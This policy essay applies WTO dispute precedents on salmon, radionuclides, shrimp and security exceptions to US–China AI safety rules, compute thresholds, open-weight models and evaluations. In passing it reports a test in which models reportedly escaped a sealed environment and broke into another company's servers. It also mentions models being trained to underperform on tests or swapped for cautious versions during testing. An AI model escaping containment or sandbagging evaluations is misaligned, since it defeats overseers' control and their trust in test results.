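After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, South Korea required extra radiation tests on Japanese food and later banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan challenged the ban for 28 fishery products and had a great deal of test data. When Korea tightened its rules in 2013, fewer than 1% of Japanese food samples exceeded Korea's limit of 100 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

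The panel compared these results with tests of food from elsewhere. Most products from both sources were under the limit, so it concluded that similar conditions prevailed in Japan and other countries, and that Korea had discriminated under Article 2.3. It also found a disguised restriction based on the discrimination alone, without examining Japan's claim that Korean officials had made protectionist statements.

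The WTO Appellate Body reversed these findings in 2019. Article 2.3 covers all relevant conditions in a country, including those that have not yet shown up in its products. The panel had noted that radioactive material can be more concentrated near its source. One of its experts had said that caesium levels in Japanese food were likely to be higher than elsewhere, even though both were very low. The panel never explained why being under the same limit made the potential for contamination similar.

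Korea had also defined its level of protection in three parts: radioactivity in food had to stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, be as low as reasonably achievable, and give consumers a dose below 1 millisievert a year. Japan proposed testing for caesium alone, and the panel found that this would keep the dose under 1 millisievert. The Appellate Body objected that the panel had accepted all three parts but effectively tested only one. The panel could have ruled that the other two were too vague to use, but it did not. The Appellate Body did not decide whether conditions in Japan were similar to those in other countries, so the ban survived without any finding that it was lawful.

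An AI test score has the same limitation as a caesium reading. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each give dangerous instructions in 3 out of 1,000 attempts, but one developer guards its model's weights better, so they have a 2% chance of being stolen each year, compared with 20% for the other's. A thief could strip out the safeguards, so the danger from theft differs tenfold despite the identical scores. A developer might also retrain its model after the test, or give testers a more cautious version than customers get.

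This creates a loophole, because no two countries have identical conditions. A government could ban any Chinese model, whatever its score, by saying that conditions are different in China, and Beijing could do the same to American models. The Appellate Body's reasoning limits this, because a condition counts only if it could affect the product and is relevant to the measure's aim and the specific risk. If the worry is stolen weights, the proposer should explain how poor security leads to harm and apply the same security standard to its own companies. Developers should then pass or fail on their security, whether they are Chinese or American.

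### Sincere, and still unfair

WTO members took up the salmon ruling on 6 November 1998, at the same meeting as a ruling on American shrimp imports (WTO's *Minutes of Meeting*, 1998). The shrimp case arose under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions to trade rules, for example to protect health or conserve natural resources. Its opening clause, much like Article 2.3, bars governments from applying such measures in ways that discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that restrict trade in disguise.

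Shrimp trawlers often drown sea turtles. The United States required its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that guide turtles out of the net through an opening. A 1989 law also barred shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles, unless American officials certified them. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

The Appellate Body accepted that the law was a genuine conservation measure and also bound American fishermen. The United States lost because of how it had applied the law. Officials certified countries only if they adopted essentially the American programme, whatever the conditions in their own waters. They turned away shrimp caught with the approved devices if the boats came from an uncertified country. Caribbean and western Atlantic countries had three years to adapt, while the complainants had about four months. The United States had negotiated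 a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the complainants. Countries that applied for certification got no hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal. The judges found arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, so they did not need to decide whether there was also a disguised restriction.

The United States kept the import ban but revised its guidelines to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own. It also opened talks with countries in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia returned to the WTO and argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban imports. In 2001 the Appellate Body disagreed, because requiring an agreement would have given every negotiating country a veto. It ruled that the United States could keep the ban as long as it continued serious, good-faith efforts to reach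 an agreement.

A government worried about a dangerous AI capability could use the same reasoning to act before its rival agrees. It would have to recognise other methods that work equally well, and keep negotiating. But the shrimp ruling shows how a sincere government can end up with a rule that looks like protectionism to the countries it affects.

### Warning signals for AI rules

These cases suggest signs of protectionism that a rival could look for in an AI safety rule and a drafter could remove before publishing the rule. None of these signs is proof. McKenzie (2004), in *Health and Environmental Protection in International Trade Law*, noted that WTO rulings had gone against the national measure in all but one dispute over health or the environment. Some of those measures may have been protectionist, she wrote, while others may have lacked a scientific basis or restricted trade more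 than necessary. A government can also respond with contrary evidence, as the EC did when it pointed to the limits on its own farmers.

| Warning signal | Case | What it could look like in an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| A milder rule for an equal or greater risk | *Australia–Salmon* | Foreign open-weight models face a ban for hacking ability, while domestic ones with the same ability stay available |
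| A very large difference in treatment | *Australia–Salmon* | Foreign developers may not sell at all, while domestic developers file a voluntary report |
| No proper risk assessment | *Australia–Salmon* | The agency names dangers but never estimates their likelihood or how far the rule would reduce them |
| An unexplained change of conclusion | *Australia–Salmon* | A draft recommends testing and the final order imposes a ban, with no new evidence |
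| Weak controls at home (a minor signal until someone establishes the facts) | *Australia–Salmon* | Officials inspect imported models but not the same kinds of model inside domestic companies |
| A list of dangers so long that no other product shares them all | *Australia–Salmon* | An order combines hacking, propaganda and data collection to make one foreign model look unique |
| An appeal to "different conditions" with no link to the risk | *Korea–Radionuclides* | Officials cite a country's laws without explaining how they could make its models more dangerous |
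| A demand for the same method instead of the same result | *US–Shrimp* | Only one government's tests count, even if another laboratory catches the same dangerous models |
| Refusal of a product that complies, because of where it comes from | *US–Shrimp* | A model passes every test but stays banned because its home government has not copied the law |
| Unequal deadlines or unequal efforts to negotiate | *US–Shrimp* | Allies' developers get two years to adapt and the rival's get sixty days |
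| Decisions without reasons or a right of appeal | *US–Shrimp* | A developer learns that its model failed but not which requirement it missed |

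## When a government pleads national security

The tests from the salmon and shrimp cases work only if the accused government is willing to defend its rule. It can try to avoid this by saying that the rule protects national security and that outsiders have no right to judge it. This plea is easy to make for AI rules because a model that repairs a bank's software may also find the weak points in an army's network.

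### Who judges a security interest

Article XXI of the GATT contains the security exceptions to the trade rules for goods. A government may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take "action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or to other goods supplied to armed forces, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

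Governments disagree about what the words "which it considers" cover. Russia and the United States have argued that a government judges the whole question for itself, so a panel must stop its review as soon as a government invokes the exception. On this view, no state will let trade lawyers who have never seen its intelligence reports overrule it on defence. The opposing view is that a government judges only whether its action is necessary, while a panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency. Otherwise, any government could escape any trade obligation by invoking the exception, and the exception's list of three situations would be pointless.

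The clause on military supplies matters most for AI because it applies in peacetime and covers goods supplied "indirectly" to armed forces. An advanced chip could fall under it even if a civilian company buys it, though how broadly "indirectly" applies is unsettled.

### What the transit panel was willing to check

The first WTO ruling on Article XXI came in April 2019. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, reprints the main passages.

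Russia said the panel had no power to review its plea, but the panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine had met that definition since 2014, and the panel did not need to decide who was to blame.

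The panel gave Russia more freedom to decide what its security required, but only within the limits of good faith. A government may not escape its obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests. It must describe its security interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. The measure must also at least plausibly protect that interest. Russia met these requirements and won the case.

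Suppose Washington barred all American businesses from using Chinese AI models, saying the models might contain hidden instructions to sabotage the power grid. That explanation would make a ban plausible for electricity companies, but it would not explain why a bakery should be barred from using a Chinese model for its accounts, so the wider ban would need another reason.

The standard is still easy to meet. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the same dispute, found obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions and questioned whether they were plausible security measures. Because those restrictions could pass the test, a rival would learn little from it about whether an AI rule serves commerce.

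### Steel tariffs and the American refusal

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries the country needed for its defence. According to a trade law blog post, the United States could probably show an emergency, given its military operations abroad, but would struggle to connect those operations to the tariffs.

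The case ended at the earlier step. On 9 December 2022, panels ruling on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye held that the worldwide steel overcapacity cited by the United States was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. Twelve days later, another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panel accepted that the United States was deeply concerned about human rights there, but found that relations had not deteriorated far enough to be an emergency.

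By that reasoning, a government that called its AI rivalry an emergency in 2026 would have to explain why Trump and Xi met three times that year.

The Biden administration rejected the steel rulings, saying it would not hand decisions about essential security to WTO panels and would keep the tariffs. It appealed in January 2023, which left the rulings without legal force. In June 2025, Trump raised both tariffs to 50%.

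### China's complaint about chips

Three days after the steel rulings, China asked for consultations over US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, in a case known as DS615. Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that Beijing was already accusing Washington of overstretching national security. The United States agreed to talk but maintained that the WTO could not review security questions, and USTR repeated this reservation in its reply to Taiwan's request to join the talks. The United States admitted Taiwan, whose companies had 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, and turned Russia away because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

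China could have asked for a panel after 60 days. Nearly four years later, there is no public sign that it has.

Even a victory would have done China little good, because the United States could have appealed as it did over steel. China may also have had reason to avoid a ruling in its favor. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of how governments raise digital trade complaints at the WTO, suggests that a government may hesitate to have a policy declared unlawful if it might want to use the policy itself. China has its own export controls and cybersecurity laws that it justifies on national security grounds.

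### Appealing to an empty bench

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so the United States was able to block every appointment on its own, and no judges are left. Washington complains that the judges made new rules instead of applying the agreed ones. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States said that the limits on judges protect its sovereignty by keeping it from being subject to rules Congress has not approved.

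While an appeal is pending, the losing side does not have to change its measure and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, so appeals to it stay pending indefinitely. In February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time. It also appealed to the Appellate Body after a panel upheld Chinese claims against American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

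Nothing that happened later in 2026 changed this. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that WTO ministers spent a day discussing reform in Yaoundé in March and reached no meaningful outcome. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. Members held a session in October on making panel reports final, which would close the loophole, but they have not agreed on anything. Some governments, including China, have promised to take appeals between themselves to arbitration. The United States has not joined them, so the arrangement cannot settle a dispute between it and China.

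Panel reports still have some use in negotiations. In July 2026, a panel issued its report on China's complaint about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles. Instead of adopting or appealing it, the two governments have repeatedly asked for more time to seek a settlement, most recently until 17 December.

### Do these agreements cover AI at all?

The SPS Agreement covers only food safety and animal and plant health, so it does not apply to AI models. The tests in the previous two sections can guide someone drafting an AI rule, but neither the United States nor China could sue under them.

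The closest substitute is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which governs product rules that the SPS Agreement doesn't cover, such as safety standards for electrical goods. But it applies only to goods, and AI also affects trade through services and data flows (Benifei 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*).

| AI rule | Agreement most likely to apply | What a security plea does |
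|---|---|---|
| Safety test for AI inside an imported robot | TBT Agreement | Names a legitimate aim, but the rule must still be necessary |
| Ban on a foreign chatbot that runs over the internet | General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) | Invokes an exception much like Article XXI |
| Ban on downloading a foreign open-weight model | Unsettled, since a download could be a good or a service | Depends on which agreement applies |
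| Limit on chip exports | GATT | Invokes Article XXI |
| Cap on the size of domestic training runs | Probably none, since nothing crosses a border | Nothing to excuse |

Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a mandatory product rule may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, given the risks of not meeting it. National security is a listed objective, so a government that pleads it still has to show that a milder rule would not achieve it. India once argued that its technology rules fell outside the agreement because their purpose was national security. The United States, which supported the complaint against India, answered that the list includes national security, according to Lachmann.

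The TBT Agreement also forbids governments to treat imported products less favourably than similar domestic ones, and requires them to notify other members of many draft rules in advance. It is weaker than the SPS Agreement in that it has no equivalent of Article 5.5, so a government does not break it merely by being stricter about one danger than about another of the same size. It also doesn't require a formal risk assessment, although panels consider the available science when they weigh the risk.

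### Complaints without a court

Governments can object to each other's rules, including drafts, by raising a *specific trade concern* in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. The government responsible for the rule replies, and others may join in. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products up to mid-2025. Of these, 19 were about China's rules, 16 about the EU's and only 3 about the United States'. Lachmann links the low American figure to Washington's market-driven approach, which produces few comprehensive rules.

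The main AI case is China's concern about the EU's AI Act, a broad law on AI systems. China first raised eight points, including that the law defined AI systems too broadly. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with that of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. China later dropped the point, though the definition stayed broad. Citing a shared standard is a sensible defence, but the overlap gave China little reassurance because China does not belong to the OECD.

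Complaints about China's own rules have fared no better. Between 2017 and November 2025, other governments raised concerns about its Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, and by the end both sides were mostly repeating themselves. Beijing did abandon another cybersecurity measure while the committee was discussing it.

The committee held a session on standards for AI and other emerging technologies in November 2025. At its 100th meeting a year later, members discussed 79 concerns and reported progress on three, including one about Indonesia's halal law (*WTO's Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting (2026)*). No digital concern in Lachmann's survey had become a formal dispute.

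In June 2026 China made a related complaint to the WTO's services council about a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The draft would let the EU label countries as cybersecurity concerns because of "non-technical risks" and shut their suppliers out of parts of 18 sectors. *China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act, alleging protectionism* (Kanth, 2026) reports that China called this industrial protectionism in disguise and asked the EU to delete or rewrite the labels. The objection has some force, because a supplier cannot change its nationality the way it can fix a software flaw.

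### Are the trade tests idle?

Plenty of evidence supports the view that the trade tests are useless when a government pleads national security. The United States kept its steel tariffs after losing at the WTO, and China did not take its chip complaint past the first stage. Lachmann concluded that national security had informally become a "quasi-exception" in committee discussions, even though the TBT Agreement lists it as an aim that governments must justify.

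The tests could help even without a court. A government could publish its answers as a self-audit, and rivals could use the same terms to say exactly what they object to. Lachmann argued that repeated complaints keep "justification pressure" on a government, and there are signs that discussion can work. By late 2025, members had reported full or partial solutions to 347 of 619 concerns in the SPS committee, or 56%. In the WTO's Goods Council the figure was 35% of 241 concerns, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). In the TBT committee it was only 25 of 886, and none of the 25 was digital. The TBT figure is probably too low, because members seldom record outcomes there. Some reported solutions may also have had nothing to do with the committees. Still, discussion seems to work much better for fruit and meat than for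 technologies that governments connect with their power.

Without a judge, governments and lobbyists can also misuse terms such as "discriminatory". *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster, 2026), an article for the American think tank ITIF, called European digital rules discriminatory partly because US companies had paid 83% of all fines under the EU's privacy law while supplying 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services. These figures show an unequal burden, but they would show discrimination in effect only if American companies had not broken the law more often or more seriously than others, which the import share does not measure.

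The tests won't force Washington or Beijing to withdraw an AI rule, as sceptics say, but a self-audit is still worth demanding if it contains claims that the rival can check. "National security" is not such a claim. If Washington said that a particular Chinese model inserts flaws into the code it writes for power companies, Chinese and independent researchers could test the model for them. If they found none, Washington would have to produce better evidence or narrow the ban. Chinese orders against American models should be held to the same standard. Some evidence will come from spies, and neither government will publish it. In those cases, the drafters could limit the rule to the uses that the published evidence supports, or make it expire sooner.

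## Choosing what triggers the rule: nationality, computing power or measured ability

Every AI safety rule needs a trigger, a fact that brings it into force. The four main candidates are the developer's nationality, the computation used in training, the model's measured ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, and how the model is used. The choice largely decides who bears the burden, so a drafter can lose a rival's trust before anyone has discussed evidence.

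| Trigger | What a rival can check | How a developer could avoid it | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality or legal jurisdiction | Company registration and ownership | Move headquarters, or let a foreign company sell the model under its own name | Developers from the named country |
| Training computation | Rough estimates from outside, better ones with access to data centres | Train more efficiently, or copy a stronger model's outputs | Developers with the most chips |
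| Measured ability | Test results, if the rival can repeat the tests | Submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly on the test | Developers of the ablest models |
| Use | Public products and contracts, but little private use | Describe the use as something else | Businesses in the restricted fields |

A rule triggered by use interferes least with a rival's companies, because their models stay on sale for every use the rule does not name. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, although amendments in July 2026 gave organisations more time to prepare for them, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. But someone planning to attack a water plant will not declare that use, and uses are hard to separate even when users are honest. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article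 by a former US State Department official, points out that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor.

Nationality is the easiest trigger to check, but it can miss models the rule is meant to cover. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have incorporated models from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to Just Security, so a customer may be using a Chinese model without buying anything from a Chinese company.

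### Compute thresholds in force

A *compute threshold* is a legal trigger set at an amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act has two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, reports that developers must supply technical documentation and a copyright policy from 10^23 operations. From 10^25, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model for the top tier. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* applies these duties wherever the provider is established, so the wording is neutral about nationality. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover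 or €15 million.

The United States has no federal threshold, because the Trump administration revoked the Biden order that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, a condition meant to spare smaller companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has almost the same scope. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research. Illinois has approved a similar law that requires outside evaluation.

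Congress may override these state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft described in September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Outsiders have trouble telling which models these laws cover, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used in training. CSIS, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Newer flagship models probably exceed that threshold too. An older Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, which would leave it outside California's law. When Epoch estimated computation from benchmark scores for models whose true figure it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.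 A rival can therefore tell 10^24 from 10^26 without inspection, but it can't settle a dispute about a model near the threshold.

### Why the thresholds weaken

The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the EU's upper threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A government that moves a threshold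 should publish the safety reason, or a rival will assume that domestic companies asked for the change.

The computation needed to reach any given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The low estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. The high one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measured how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less computation between 2023 and 2025. That paper forecast a reduction of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between twofold and 200-fold.

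An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 25 months if the requirement falls threefold a year, or after nine months if it falls twentyfold. A legislature that needs two years to amend its threshold might just keep up with the slower rate but not the faster one.

*Distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs, is one way to catch up with less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's comparable o1. It estimates that distillation could cut the computation needed several times over, though probably not tenfold. Smaller models distilled from R1 performed worse than R1 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%.

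Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Beijing company Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, according to Just Security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model "somewhat distilled". New York's legislators once planned to cover distilled models by name but dropped the clause. CSIS noted that the clause might have missed small, powerful models made by another technique.

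Thresholds also ignore the computation a model uses after training. A developer can have a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 with these methods. The paper concludes that thresholds remain useful for picking out models to examine, but cannot regulate what happens after training.

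A treaty could try to stop the erosion by limiting research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations, monitoring those above 10^22, and restricting research that would make smaller runs more powerful. They proposed checking the limits by tracking AI chips. They conceded that the plan would give up America's technological lead, so it would not be capability-neutral. They accepted this because they put the danger of extinction first, but a government that doubts the danger will mainly notice the lost lead.

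### The same test score under four rules

Suppose Developer A, in Country A, trains a model with 10^27 operations, and Developer B, in Country B, trains one with 8 × 10^24. Both models score 70% on a test of cyberattack skill, and experts regard any score above 60% as dangerous.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Country A bans models from Country B | Exempt | Banned |
| Safety duties above 10^26 operations | Covered | Exempt |
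| EU duties from 10^25 operations | Covered | Exempt unless the AI Office names the model |
| Safety duties above 60% on the test | Covered | Covered |

Developer B matched the score with 1/125 of the computation. At the twentyfold rate, a developer could do this by starting about 19 months later. At the threefold rate, it would have to wait more than four years or find other ways to reduce computation, such as distillation.

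The two models are equally dangerous, but the nationality rule regulates only Country B's and the 10^26 threshold regulates only Country A's. Country B can fairly object to the ban, and Country A to the threshold, because the models' measured risk does not justify treating them differently. Country B might defend the threshold by saying that a model as large as A's probably has other dangerous abilities that the cyberattack test does not measure. That is a good reason to test A's model more widely, but it does not justify leaving B's untested.

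One solution is to use computing power to decide which models must be tested and measured ability to decide which duties follow. If every model trained with more than 10^24 operations had to take the test, both models would face the same duties. Drafters could keep the initial test cheap, since many models would have to take it and most would pass. The threshold would still need to be lowered regularly, and the governments would have to agree on the test, which is harder when one side writes it.

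An identical duty can still fall harder on one developer. Suppose a score above 60% obliges a developer to spend $20 million on security and outside testing. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for developer A, which earns $20 billion a year, and 10% for developer B, which earns $200 million. If A built its security and testing teams before the rule existed, it might need to spend only another $2 million, or 0.01% of revenue. As a share of revenue, the rule would then cost B a thousand times as much as A, and A's government would find it easy to propose.

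This does not make the rule unfair on its own, because a small company's dangerous model can do as much damage as a large company's. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as California does for most duties, would leave B's model unregulated. It would be better to keep the duty and change who pays. If complying cost the two companies $40 million in total and they split it in proportion to revenue, A would owe about $39.6 million and B about $400,000. A would object to subsidising a competitor, so each government would more likely have to pay for tests of its own companies' models. B's government could still complain if a cheaper procedure would catch the same dangers.

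### Access controls and open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Suppose a rule requires every developer to check who its users are, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who misuses the model. A developer that publishes its weights can't do any of this once people have downloaded them, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can. The rule names no country, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described open-weight models as a category led by Chinese companies.

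Moonshot published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Publishing weights lets a company gain influence even if it lacks the hardware to serve every user. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* said that limited computing power, partly a result of US chip controls, makes this more attractive to Chinese developers. American chip controls have therefore encouraged the practice that an American access rule would forbid, and Beijing could cite this as evidence that the rule is a disguised restriction.

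The case for the rule is that published weights carry extra risks, because nobody can recall them and users can strip out their safeguards. The leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and Barnett classed the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Some models also have few safeguards to remove. Just Security reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. On this view, Chinese companies bear a heavier burden because they choose to publish, and an American company that published an equally dangerous model would face the same rule.

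Opponents answer that the danger depends on what a model can do, and most open-weight models can't do anything catastrophic. Access controls also miss some dangers of closed models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) described an internal OpenAI test in which models reportedly escaped a sealed environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, which no check on customers would have prevented. Chatham House also argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall hardest on British firms that can't afford the largest American labs' fees. Published weights are easier for a rival to verify, because anyone with enough hardware can test them without the developer's permission.

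Critics suspect a commercial motive as well. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that the heads of US labs would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. They might also think the models are dangerous, but the closed labs would gain customers from the rule either way, so their support is weak evidence that it is needed.

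The risk justifies treating published weights differently only for models with a dangerous ability. Suppose Chinese developers publish 20 open-weight models and American developers publish five. A blanket access rule would stop all 25, 80% of them Chinese. If testers first removed each model's safeguards and measured its hacking skill, they might find three dangerous Chinese models and one dangerous American one. A rule triggered by ability would stop only those four. Chinese models would still make up 75% of them, but Beijing could check the reason for each decision, and the 21 harmless models would remain available.

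The risk also depends on when a model is published. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the best closed models. If software companies have already used an equally skilled closed model to find and fix their security flaws, publishing an open one adds less danger. A rule on hacking ability could therefore allow publication after a fixed period of controlled access, which would let open-weight developers keep their business. A delay would do much less good for a model that could help design a biological weapon, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.

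### Jurisdiction as a risk in itself

Some dangers do depend on which government can give a developer orders. A test shows how a model behaves today, but a government could later order the developer to alter the model or hand over customers' data. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky because Russian law obliged it to cooperate with the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on how well its software worked. In January 2025, the department applied similar reasoning to a whole category of products, barring certain connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Just Security presents both measures as precedents for restricting Chinese AI models.

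Beijing can reply that every state can compel its own firms, as Washington did with its order barring foreigners from Fable. A foreign hospital that depended on the model could have lost it overnight, through no fault of its own or of Anthropic's. China could cite that order to justify banning American models, just as Washington cites Chinese law. Americans may answer, correctly, that their companies can fight an order in court more effectively than Chinese ones, but this does little to protect a foreign customer if the order is secret or the company chooses to comply.

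The jurisdiction argument is also much stronger for hosted services than for downloaded weights. Moonshot could change what its own servers send to customers, but it can't alter a file that an American company runs on its own machines. The remaining worry is a flaw planted before release. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe weaknesses when prompts mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The finding doesn't show intent, but outsiders can investigate it because the weights are public.

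Nationality can also enter a rule through the choice of tests. Just Security proposes standards that any model could pass, "American or foreign", and expects joint testing with allies to make restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. But its list of things to measure includes ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which targets models from particular countries. The article also calls for the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers. Chinese officials who read both proposals would have good reason to distrust the standards, even if the hacking tests were fair.

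A drafter could replace the nationality test with conditions that address the danger directly. In power grids and other critical systems, any model from a foreign developer would have to run on servers in the user's country, send no data abroad, and accept no updates until local testers had examined them. Washington and Beijing could adopt the same text. Chinese open-weight developers could easily meet the hosting condition, but American companies that keep their weights secret would be reluctant to place them on servers in China. This time the burden would fall mainly on the American side, and Washington would have to decide whether the danger to a power grid justified the unequal burden.

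## What happens when one side writes the tests

If a rule depends on an AI model's abilities, somebody has to measure them. *Evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, produce figures that look objective, but the evaluator chooses the tasks, sets the model's working conditions and decides how much each task counts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published evaluations of several Chinese models since September 2025, and they show how much those choices can affect the conclusions.

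### Two months behind or eight

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek had already published scores from tests it chose, and these put V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's table covers nine tests in five fields:

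| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | no score | 63% | 46% |
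| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 749 | 999 | 800 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of those three. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hard puzzles from a hacking practice site, and PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language.

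PortBench is a *held-out test*, which the evaluator keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on it. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps its ARC-AGI-2 set private, though a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. Secrecy matters because a model can score well on a public test just by having seen the answers in training. The mathematics tests were also too easy to show much of a gap, since all four models scored at least 90%. DeepSeek's choice of tests probably did make V4 look better than it is, but DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench to check whether its tasks are fair.

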